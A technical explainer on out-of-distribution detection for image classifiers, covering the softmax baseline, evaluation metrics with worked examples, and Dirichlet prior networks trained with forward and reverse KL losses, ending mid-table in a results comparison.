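# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with prior networks, auxiliary networks and error-correcting output codes

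## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike the data it learned from. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 must assign every input to one of these ten classes, even a photograph of a house number.

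An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, formally defines one distribution as OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies where the other has almost none. In practice, the benchmark uses class labels to decide what counts as OOD. An image of an apple or a mountain is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because neither is a CIFAR-10 class. A blurred image of a dog is not OOD, even if it comes from a different camera, because "dog" is one of the classes and the classifier should get it right.

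A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x, with higher scores for more unusual inputs. It flags the input if S(x) is at least a threshold λ and otherwise accepts the classifier's answer. The main difficulty is finding a good S. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the problem to the "closed-set assumption" that test data will resemble training data. Researchers in several related fields study the problem under other names. Open-set recognition is nearly the same task, while anomaly detection usually doesn't use class labels, and its training data sometimes already contains anomalies.

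### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three logits raises the probability of cat to 0.87. Subtracting 10 from each logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. An input with little evidence for any class can therefore end up with the same probabilities as a clear photograph of a cat. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, describes this as zero-sum competition between the classes and says it can inflate confidence on OOD inputs.

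The exponential in the softmax makes the problem worse because a small increase in a logit can change the probabilities a lot. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

Training a classifier to tell cats from dogs rewards only the features that separate the two. If an airplane shares some of those features, nothing in the training discourages the classifier from confidently labeling it "dog", as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

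*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input x to a ReLU network, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1 as x is multiplied by a growing number α. ReLU networks, which are very common, are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) within each. Beyond some value of α, αx stays in a single region, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α. Dividing the logits by a constant does not help, because the gaps still grow without limit.

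The theorem does not apply directly to images because it needs inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded. The softmax also does better on images than we would expect from these arguments. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report that it separates OOD images from in-distribution ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They explain that a deep network acts as a filter for the features of its own classes. Unfamiliar images tend to activate those features weakly or in odd combinations, which tends to lower the confidence. They found that the softmax's failures were due more to OOD images overlapping with the training data in the network's last layer than to runaway extrapolation.

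### The baseline, and two ways to measure a list of probabilities

Hendrycks and Gimpel turned this observation into the field's historical starting point, the maximum softmax probability baseline. The score is the largest class probability with its sign reversed:

S(x) = −maxₖ pₖ

The baseline needs no retraining and no examples of OOD data. It still reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the random noise that received 91% confidence, because real digits mostly received higher confidence. So the probability is decent for ranking inputs, even though it is a poor guide by itself. Results varied widely, with an AUROC of 0.95 for photographs of scenes against CIFAR-10, 0.85 for typeface letters against handwritten digits, and only 0.61 for blog posts given to a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text. The same paper also tried an auxiliary decoder, which reconstructs the input. Ten years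 on, *VOLTA* (2026) still describes the baseline as the simplest and most widely used, and even Li and colleagues, who think the whole approach is misconceived, call it highly competitive.

The largest probability ignores how the rest is spread out. Entropy takes the whole list into account:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes. With natural logarithms, the list (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.11, and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three classes. Entropy can be used by itself as an OOD score.

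The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one list of probabilities p is from another list q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from one probability distribution, p, to another, q, is zero when the two are identical and large when p puts weight where q puts almost none. Its value depends on the direction: from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) it is 0.51, while in the other direction it is 0.37. Anyone who trains a network with it must therefore choose a direction, and the choice can matter a good deal. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence from a uniform distribution as a score, and its results closely tracked those of the baseline.

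### Near and far, ambiguous and unfamiliar

For an app that tells apples from pears, a quince is near OOD because it is a new class of the same general kind, while a glove is far OOD. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the near inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier are photographs of other objects, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenery. *COOkeD* (2025) defines the terms slightly differently. Near inputs differ only in class, while far inputs also differ in visual appearance.

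Far inputs are usually, but not always, easier to detect than near ones. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) tested ordinary softmax classifiers, mostly using entropy as the detection score. With 200 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the AUROC was 0.84 on near inputs and 0.91 on far ones. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 0.81 and 0.80. The ImageNet gap is partly a result of how the test sets were chosen, because Zhang and colleagues sorted them into near and far by how well detectors did on them. Detection performance still varies between test sets. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the baseline's AUROC ranges from 0.72 to 0.88 across five ImageNet test sets.

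Uncertainty can also be classified by its cause. Data uncertainty arises when the classes themselves overlap, so more training would not resolve it. For example, a scrawled figure on an envelope may lie halfway between a 1 and a 7. Distributional uncertainty arises when the input is unlike anything in the training data, such as a picture of a shirt given to the same digit reader. Pearce and colleagues, who give both examples, call the first kind aleatoric and the second epistemic. "Epistemic" often has a broader meaning; *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) uses it for all uncertainty that stems from limited, biased or incomplete training data.

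A softmax classifier can return fifty-fifty for the scrawl and fifty-fifty for the shirt, and then no function of its probabilities can tell them apart. Li and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They took ImageNet photographs that contain several of the listed objects, so that more than one label is right, and compared them with OOD photographs. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite failure occurred too: on images of striped textures, which are OOD, the classifiers were about as sure of themselves as on their own data, and detection fell to roughly chance. (A Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over whole lists of class probabilities, at least has room for the difference.)

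### Scoring the detector

Suppose a detector gives four in-distribution inputs the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs the scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Here there are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The OOD scores 0.7 and 0.8 are higher than all four in-distribution scores, and 0.4 is higher than three of them but below 0.6. So 11 of the 12 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.917. Equivalently, it is the area under the curve that plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as the threshold varies.

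FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is measured at a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts at least 95% of in-distribution inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold. With four in-distribution inputs, at least 95% means all four, so the threshold must be just above 0.6. The detector then accepts the OOD input at 0.4, so FPR95 is one in three. A detector can therefore have an AUROC above 0.9 and still miss a third of OOD inputs.

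AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of OOD inputs caught. One standard way to compute it is to go down the list from the highest score and average the precision at each OOD input. Here the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the AUPR is 0.917, which matches the AUROC only by coincidence. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how rare OOD inputs are. If each in-distribution input is replaced with ten copies, the AUROC stays at 0.917, but the third precision drops to 3/13 and the AUPR falls to 0.74.

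Papers also disagree about which group is "positive". Some count OOD inputs as positive, since they are what the detector looks for, and others count in-distribution inputs. AUROC comes out the same either way. The other two do not, as the seven scores show:

| Measure | In-distribution counted as positive | OOD counted as positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| AUPR | 0.95 | 0.917 |
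| FPR95 | 33% (OOD inputs accepted) | 25% (in-distribution inputs flagged) |

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, use the first convention, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *What Information Matters?* (2026) uses the second. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that two papers can report "FPR95" and mean different quantities, and that some never specify which. They list Hendrycks and Gimpel among those who treat in-distribution inputs as positive, while Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent for treating OOD inputs as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel computed AUPR both ways. On one set of news stories, of which 4.5% were OOD, AUPR was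 1.00 with in-distribution stories as positive and 0.56 with OOD stories as positive.

The choice between AUROC and FPR95 often matters little for picking a detector. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on systems that learn by trial and error, the same detector came first on both measures for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. The choice matters more for anyone deploying a detector, because a deployed detector must use one threshold for every input. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrated this with ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score by Liang and colleagues. They fixed a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. At that threshold, ODIN also accepted 4% of one set of OOD object photographs, 11% of a set of scenes and 51% of a set of house numbers, even though its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90.

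The hardest practical problem is that OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 that are OOD and raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900, so only 1.8% of its alarms are right. On a test set split evenly between OOD and in-distribution inputs, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right. For even half of its alarms to be right when 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09% while still catching 90% of OOD inputs, and benchmarks seldom test false-alarm rates close to that low.

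Three families of methods try to do better than the softmax score. Dirichlet prior networks output a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities. Auxiliary networks work beside the classifier and evaluate its inputs or outputs. Error-correcting output codes give each class a redundant string of bits, so an unfamiliar input may produce a string that matches no class. The term "prior network" also has an unrelated meaning, a network with fixed random weights whose outputs another network learns to reproduce on the training data. If the second network reproduces them poorly for a new input, that input is probably unfamiliar.

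## How does a Dirichlet prior network tell an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one?

A softmax classifier choosing between two digits can return fifty-fifty for both an ambiguous scrawl and a picture of a shirt. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) proposed a classifier that outputs a distribution over lists of class probabilities instead of a single list. For the scrawl, the distribution should be narrow and centred on the fifty-fifty list. For the shirt, it should spread over all possible lists. Both distributions average to fifty-fifty, but a detector can tell the two inputs apart by measuring the spread.

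### Points in a triangle

With three classes, any set of probabilities that adds up to 1 corresponds to one point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one class, the centre an even split among all three, and the middle of an edge an even split between two classes with the third ruled out. Mathematicians call the equivalent shape for any number of classes a simplex.

An ordinary classifier maps each input to one point in the triangle. An ensemble, which is a group of separately trained networks, gives several points. The points cluster when the networks make similar predictions, even if each predicts an even split between the classes. Ideally, they scatter on inputs unlike the training data. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network many times with some of its units randomly switched off. Both methods need many runs per input, and Malinin and Gales argue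 that it is hard to guarantee that the points will scatter when they should.

Their alternative is a single network that outputs the density from which such a cloud of points might have come. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still treats such networks as a distinct family, because one pass through one network gives the uncertainty directly.

Formally, Malinin and Gales write the probability of class k for an input x, given the training data D, as

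P(k | x, D) = ∬ P(k | p) f(p | x, θ) g(θ | D) dp dθ

Here p is a list of class probabilities and θ stands for the network's weights. The first factor is just pₖ, and it carries the data uncertainty. The second, f, is the network's distribution over lists, and it carries the distributional uncertainty. The third, g, covers "model uncertainty", which is doubt about the right weights given limited training data. Malinin and Gales then drop g and use one trained set of weights. One of the reviewers whose reports NIPS published for *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) asked why the paper discussed model uncertainty at all if it was going to assume it away. (NIPS, now NeurIPS, is a large machine-learning conference.)

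Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, illustrate the idea with petal measurements from three species of iris. They trained an ensemble of 50 networks, a dropout network, and a related type of Dirichlet network that needs no training outliers. For a point where two species overlap, the Dirichlet network put all its density between those two species. For a point far from all three, it spread its density almost evenly, while the ensemble and the dropout network still favoured two of the species. The illustration uses only a few chosen points and two measurements per flower, and images are much harder.

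### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution over K classes has one positive number per class, the concentrations α₁, …, α_K. Its density at a list p is

f(p) = Γ(α₀) / (Γ(α₁) × … × Γ(α_K)) × p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

where α₀ is the sum of the concentrations. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers between the whole ones, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole n. The fraction in front only makes the total probability equal 1. The sum α₀ is the precision of the distribution (no relation to the precision in AUPR), and a higher precision gives a sharper peak.

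If all three concentrations are 1, every exponent is zero and the Dirichlet is flat, with density Γ(3) = 2 everywhere in the triangle. Raising α₁ to 101 multiplies the density by p₁¹⁰⁰ and a constant. Since p₁¹⁰⁰ is below 0.00003 at p₁ = 0.9, nearly all the density moves into the corner for class 1. If the concentrations are below 1, the exponents are negative and the density piles up along the edges and in the corners.

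The concentrations behave like counts, as Ulmer and colleagues explain. Starting from a flat Dirichlet, each observed label of class k adds 1 to αₖ. So 100 observations of class 1 give (101, 1, 1), and 33 observations of each class give (34, 34, 34). A Dirichlet prior network does not count labels, but its output has the same meaning. Large concentrations stand for a lot of evidence, even if that evidence is evenly divided among the classes.

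The average probability of class k is αₖ/α₀. If that average is m, the standard deviation is the square root of m(1 − m)/(α₀ + 1). With parameters (34, 34, 34), each class probability averages 1/3 with a standard deviation of 0.046. With (1, 1, 1), the average is also 1/3, but the standard deviation is 0.24.

### Why ordinary training leaves the precision undetermined

To get concentrations from a network, Malinin and Gales take the exponential of each logit:

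αₖ = exp(zₖ)

The average probability αₖ/α₀ is then exactly the softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse give concentrations of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to a precision of 11.1. An ordinary softmax classifier can therefore be viewed as a Dirichlet network that outputs only the average probabilities.

Adding 3 to every logit multiplies every concentration by about 20. The precision rises to 223, and the standard deviation of the probability of cat falls from 0.14 to 0.03, but the softmax probabilities stay the same. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

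−log p_y = log α₀ − log α_y

Adding a constant c to every logit adds c to both terms on the right, so c cancels. Cross-entropy is therefore the same at a precision of 11.1 as at 223, and training with it favors neither value. A classifier trained only with cross-entropy still has a precision for each input, but that precision is more or less arbitrary. Malinin and Gales concluded that the network needs a different loss.

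### Three shapes and one loss

They wanted the network to produce one of three shapes, depending on the input:

- For a clear example of a class, a sharp peak in the corner for that class.
- For an input where classes overlap, an equally sharp peak at the centre of the triangle. The network should be sure that the odds are even.
- For an OOD input, a flat distribution, on the principle that without evidence there is no reason to favour any list over another.

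The loss has two parts, each a KL divergence from a target Dirichlet to the network's Dirichlet. On training images, the target is sharp and sits near the corner for the correct class. On training outliers, the target is flat:

L = E_in[KL(Dir(sharp) ‖ Dir(α(x)))] + E_out[KL(Dir(flat) ‖ Dir(α(x)))]

E_in is an average over training images, and E_out is an average over training outliers. Malinin and Gales set the precision of the sharp target by hand, at 1,000 for digit classifiers and 100 for CIFAR-10. They also gave each wrong class a small probability ε in the target, because a probability of zero would make the target an infinitely thin spike, which is hard to learn from. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, they added the usual cross-entropy to the loss on training images.

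The KL divergence between two Dirichlets has an exact formula, so training needs no sampling. Suppose that a three-class network returns (101, 1, 1) for an outlier. Under the flat target, the average of −ln p₁ is 1.5, and the loss is

ln 2 − ln 10,302 + 100 × 1.5 ≈ 141.5

If the network returns (2, 1, 1) instead, the loss is only 0.40, and for (1, 1, 1) it is zero. The loss therefore penalizes strong confidence on an outlier heavily but a slight preference for one class only lightly.

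Neither part of the loss has a peak at the centre of the triangle as its target, because every training label names one class. The network would have to learn the central peak from similar images with different labels, and Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, found that this loss does not produce it. Ulmer and colleagues likewise warn that the three shapes are idealised and that the usual training does not encourage them.

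Some Dirichlet-based classifiers still train on OOD examples to get sharp distributions on familiar data and flat ones elsewhere. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) uses this as one criterion for sorting such classifiers. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) applies a later version of the method to malicious software and lists the need for OOD training data among its difficulties.

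### Four ways to score the output

A detector scores each input with a single number, and Malinin and Gales compared four such scores. Two of them, the maximum probability and the entropy, use only the average class probabilities, so they measure total uncertainty.

Mutual information subtracts the data uncertainty from the total:

I = H(average list) − average of H(p)

The first term is the entropy of the average list. The second is the entropy of a single list drawn from the Dirichlet, averaged over all possible draws. If every draw is close to an even split, the two terms are nearly equal and the mutual information is close to zero. If the draws favour different classes, each has a lower entropy than their average, and the difference measures how much they disagree. The average entropy also has an exact formula:

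average of H(p) = Σ (αₖ/α₀) × (ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1))

The digamma function ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. When the concentrations are whole numbers, the difference between two of its values is a sum of fractions. For (1, 1, 1), ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.8333, so the mutual information is 1.0986 − 0.8333 = 0.2653. For (34, 34, 34), the sum runs from 1/35 to 1/102 and comes to 1.0889, so the mutual information is only 0.0097.

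The fourth score, differential entropy, measures how widely the density itself spreads over the triangle:

h = −∫ f(p) ln f(p) dp

Differential entropy is highest when the Dirichlet is flat. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative, and only comparisons between values matter. The flat Dirichlet over three classes has a density of 2 everywhere, so its differential entropy is −ln 2, or about −0.69.

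Here are the scores for one Dirichlet of each shape:

| | Confident (101, 1, 1) | Ambiguous (34, 34, 34) | Unfamiliar (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 103 | 102 | 3 |
| Maximum probability | 0.981 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Entropy | 0.109 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Mutual information | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.265 |
| Differential entropy | −7.27 | −3.45 | −0.69 |

Maximum probability is the same for the ambiguous and unfamiliar Dirichlets, and so is entropy. Mutual information is about 27 times higher for the unfamiliar Dirichlet than for the ambiguous one, and hardly differs between the ambiguous and confident ones. Differential entropy is also highest for the unfamiliar Dirichlet, but its value for the ambiguous one is about halfway between the other two. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that differential entropy also captures some data uncertainty.

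*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls the split behind mutual information arguably the most common entropy-based approach. It also notes criticism of the approach, which is set out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022).

Mutual information and differential entropy can also contradict each other. *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) points out that, with two classes, mutual information tends to keep rising as the concentrations fall towards zero, so a flat Dirichlet does not maximise it. The same happens with three classes. A Dirichlet with concentrations of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) still averages to an even split, but most of its density lies near the corners and edges. Its mutual information is 0.84, about three times that of the flat Dirichlet, so by this score the input is extremely unfamiliar.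 But its differential entropy is −13.0, even lower than the confident Dirichlet's, so by that score the input is extremely familiar.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Malinin and Gales first trained a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units on synthetic data made up of three round clouds of points, one per class. When the clouds were well apart, entropy and differential entropy were both low near the data and high elsewhere. When the clouds overlapped heavily, entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the data, but differential entropy stayed low over the whole region of training data and rose outside it, as intended.

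Training the image networks required outliers. According to the appendix, the CIFAR-10 network used CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs of different objects. The network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) used artificial images from factor analysis, a statistical model that builds each image from a limited number of underlying variables, here 50. Malinin and Gales increased the variance of these variables so that the images would fall at the edge of the region that real digits occupy.

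They compared the CIFAR-10 network with a plain classifier and with Monte Carlo dropout on three OOD datasets. The AUROC figures were:

| OOD images | Plain network, entropy | Dropout, entropy | Dirichlet network, entropy | Dirichlet network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.982 | 0.985 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.944 | 0.946 |
| Objects (TinyImageNet) | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.946 |

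The Dirichlet network did best on all three, and its result on TinyImageNet is the most impressive because those images most resemble CIFAR-10. But almost none of the improvement came from measuring the spread. On house numbers, the AUROC rose by 0.077 over the plain network, and the Dirichlet network achieved 0.074 of that using entropy, which depends only on the average list. Malinin and Gales explain that the classes in CIFAR-10 are distinct, so there is little data uncertainty that could be mistaken for unfamiliarity when using entropy.

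That is reasonable, but it leaves open what caused the improvement, because only the Dirichlet network was trained on outliers. The plain and dropout networks were not. A fairer comparison would have included an ordinary softmax classifier trained to give equal probabilities to all classes on CIFAR-100 images. Malinin and Gales discuss methods of this kind but don't include one in their image experiments. The table therefore supports the combination of Dirichlet output and training outliers, but provides little evidence about the Dirichlet output alone.

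The Dirichlet network separated MNIST's handwritten digits from OMNIGLOT, a collection of characters from many alphabets, with an AUROC of 1.000, but the plain network already reached 0.988. The reviewer who had asked about model uncertainty also objected that such high baselines might mean the task was too easy, and that the results had no error bars. Another reviewer asked for a harder dataset such as CIFAR-10. The published paper includes CIFAR-10 results, but its tables still lack error bars.

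A third reviewer pointed out that what counts as OOD depends on the application, and one of the paper's own tests shows this. SEMEION is another set of handwritten digits, which differs from MNIST mainly in having no blank margin around each digit. The Dirichlet network detected these digits as OOD with an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.929 for the plain network. Under the class-based definition in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, they are not OOD, because a digit classifier should be able to read them. In an application such as mail sorting, flagging them would probably be a fault.

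The method slightly raised the error rate, from 8.0% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4% to 0.6% on MNIST. Malinin and Gales call the difference negligible, which is fair for CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it means 50% more mistakes.

Maximum probability was the best score for finding the classifier's own mistakes on in-distribution images. On MNIST, the Dirichlet network's AUROC for this task was 0.990 with maximum probability and 0.929 with differential entropy. This makes sense because many mistakes happen where two classes overlap. The network may confidently predict that such an input is ambiguous, so the spread is small even though the answer is unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the Dirichlet network had a better AUPR than the plain network (0.527 against 0.487) but a slightly worse AUROC (0.922 against 0.924).

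Malinin and Gales concluded that maximum probability is the best score for finding misclassified inputs and differential entropy the best for finding OOD inputs, especially when the classes are hard to tell apart. The second half of that advice depends heavily on one experiment. To create data uncertainty in MNIST, they added strong random noise to the inputs, both in training and in testing. The noise had a standard deviation of 3, while the pixel values themselves ran only from −1 to 1. The AUROC for separating MNIST from OMNIGLOT changed as follows:

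| Network and score | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, entropy | 0.988 | 0.584 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.993 | 0.791 |
| Dirichlet network, entropy | 1.000 | 0.518 |
| Dirichlet network, mutual information | 0.995 | 0.223 |
| Dirichlet network, differential entropy | 1.000 | 0.998 |

With the Dirichlet network, detection using entropy fell almost to chance, as the theory predicts when the digits themselves become ambiguous. Detection using differential entropy barely changed. This is the paper's best evidence that the spread of a Dirichlet can reveal something that the average class probabilities can't.

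The result for mutual information is much harder to reconcile with the theory. Its AUROC of 0.223 is far worse than chance, since the noisy digit scored as more unfamiliar than the OMNIGLOT character in 78% of pairs. If the network had produced a sharp central peak for ambiguous digits and a flat distribution for OMNIGLOT characters, mutual information would have separated them too, as it separates (34, 34, 34) from (1, 1, 1).

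The training loss is the likely cause. In their 2019 experiments on overlapping synthetic classes, Malinin and Gales found that a network trained with this loss had higher mutual information along the boundaries between classes than far from the data. Concentrations below 1 on the noisy digits, such as (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), would explain both halves of the MNIST result, because they raise mutual information and lower differential entropy. If so, differential entropy separated the two groups partly because the network gave the ambiguous digits a Dirichlet distribution of the wrong shape.

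## Why did the first training loss fail, and what replaced it?

In their 2019 paper, Malinin and Gales traced the misshapen Dirichlets for ambiguous inputs to the way the 2018 loss combines conflicting labels.

### How conflicting labels produce a low precision

The 2019 version of the loss has slightly simpler targets. For a training image of class c, the target concentrations are

βₖ = β + 1 if k = c, and βₖ = 1 otherwise

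Malinin and Gales set β by hand, usually to 100, so with three classes the target for class 1 is (101, 1, 1). For outliers β is 0, which makes the target flat. The whole loss is

L = E_in[KL(Dir(β) ‖ Dir(α(x)))] + γ × E_out[KL(Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ Dir(α(x)))]

where the weight γ controls how much the outliers count. This is the forward KL divergence, because it runs from the target to the network's output.

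Suppose the training data contain many scrawls of the same kind, half with the label 1 and half with the label 2. They look alike, so the network has to return nearly the same Dirichlet for all of them, and training looks for the one with the lowest average loss. Write T₁ and T₂ for the two targets and Q for the network's Dirichlet. Then

½ KL(T₁‖Q) + ½ KL(T₂‖Q) = KL(½T₁ + ½T₂ ‖ Q) + constant

So the network effectively fits the average of the two targets, which has one peak in the corner for class 1, another in the corner for class 2, and almost no density in between. Forward KL becomes very large if Q has little density where the target has a lot, so Q has to cover both corners. A single Dirichlet can do that only with concentration parameters below 1.

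The exact answer takes a small calculation. At the minimum, each ln pₖ has the same average under Q as under the averaged target:

ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀) = average of ln pₖ

Under the target (101, 1, 1), ln p₁ averages −0.02, while ln p₂ and ln p₃ average −5.21. Over both targets together, the averages are −2.61, −2.61 and −5.21. Solving the three equations numerically gives concentrations of (0.280, 0.280, 0.166) and a precision of 0.73. The same loss uses a flat Dirichlet with a precision of 3 as the target for outliers, so the ambiguous scrawl gets a lower precision than an outlier.

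If just 1% of otherwise clear class 1 images are labeled as class 2, the best precision under the forward KL loss drops from 103 to about 11.

### Reversing the divergence

Malinin and Gales's remedy was to swap the two arguments, so that the loss on a training image becomes KL(Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(β)). This is the reverse KL divergence. It averages the logarithms of the target densities instead of the densities themselves, and the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is a simple function of its concentrations:

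ln Dir(p | β) = constant + Σ (βₖ − 1) ln pₖ

Averaging this over the labels averages the concentrations, so the combined target is always a single Dirichlet. For the scrawl, the average of (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1) is (51, 51, 1). Its density is proportional to p₁⁵⁰ × p₂⁵⁰, with one sharp peak at an even split between the two classes.

| | Ambiguous input, forward KL | Ambiguous input, reverse KL | Outlier, either loss |
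|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrations | (0.28, 0.28, 0.17) | (51, 51, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Precision | 0.73 | 103 | 3 |
| Average probabilities | 0.39, 0.39, 0.23 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Mutual information | 0.62 | 0.009 | 0.27 |
| Differential entropy | −4.3 | −5.2 | −0.7 |

With forward KL, class 3 gets a probability of 0.23 even though it never appears as a label. The ambiguous input scores as less familiar than the outlier on mutual information, but still as much more familiar on differential entropy. The noisy digits showed the same pattern, which fits the explanation.

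Reverse KL also contains the usual classification loss. Malinin and Gales show that reverse KL is approximately β times the cross-entropy, plus terms that push the precision towards β + K, where K is the number of classes. In the three-class example, β + K is 103. Where training images and outliers look alike, the target falls between the targets for the two groups. With γ = 1, the target for a kind of image equally common in both groups would be (51, 1, 1).

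Both losses were tested on three overlapping synthetic classes surrounded by a thin shell of outliers. The forward-KL network's estimate of data uncertainty was the same throughout the training region. The reverse-KL network's estimate was highest where the classes overlapped, and its mutual information was low in the training region and high outside it, as intended.

### What changed on real images

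The forward loss did worse as the datasets became harder. These are the error rates of the 2019 networks, averaged over five training runs:

| Dataset | Plain network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.3% | 5.7% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0% | 14.7% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4% | – | 28.1% | 26.9% |
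| TinyImageNet | 41.7% | – | 40.3% | 36.9% |

The paper has no forward-KL results for the last two datasets and describes the loss as difficult to train with many classes. The 2018 network had an error rate of only 8.5% on CIFAR-10, but its loss also included cross-entropy, which probably hid much of the problem. The 2019 comparison left cross-entropy out.

But reverse KL does not reliably classify as well as ordinary training. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, reran both losses on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 88.3% with forward KL, 90.6% with reverse KL and 94.1% with a plain network. Part of the gap may come from the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. They could train the two KL losses only with Adam, and used a different optimiser for the plain network. On CIFAR-100, where every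 network used Adam, reverse KL was only about one point behind the plain network (71.1% against 72.3%).

For OOD detection, Malinin and Gales used mutual information as the score. The outliers were CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 networks and TinyImageNet images for the CIFAR-100 networks. The AUROC figures were:

| Trained on | OOD images | Ensemble | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
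| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.895 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.932 | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.789 | – | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.856 | – | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | – | 0.578 |

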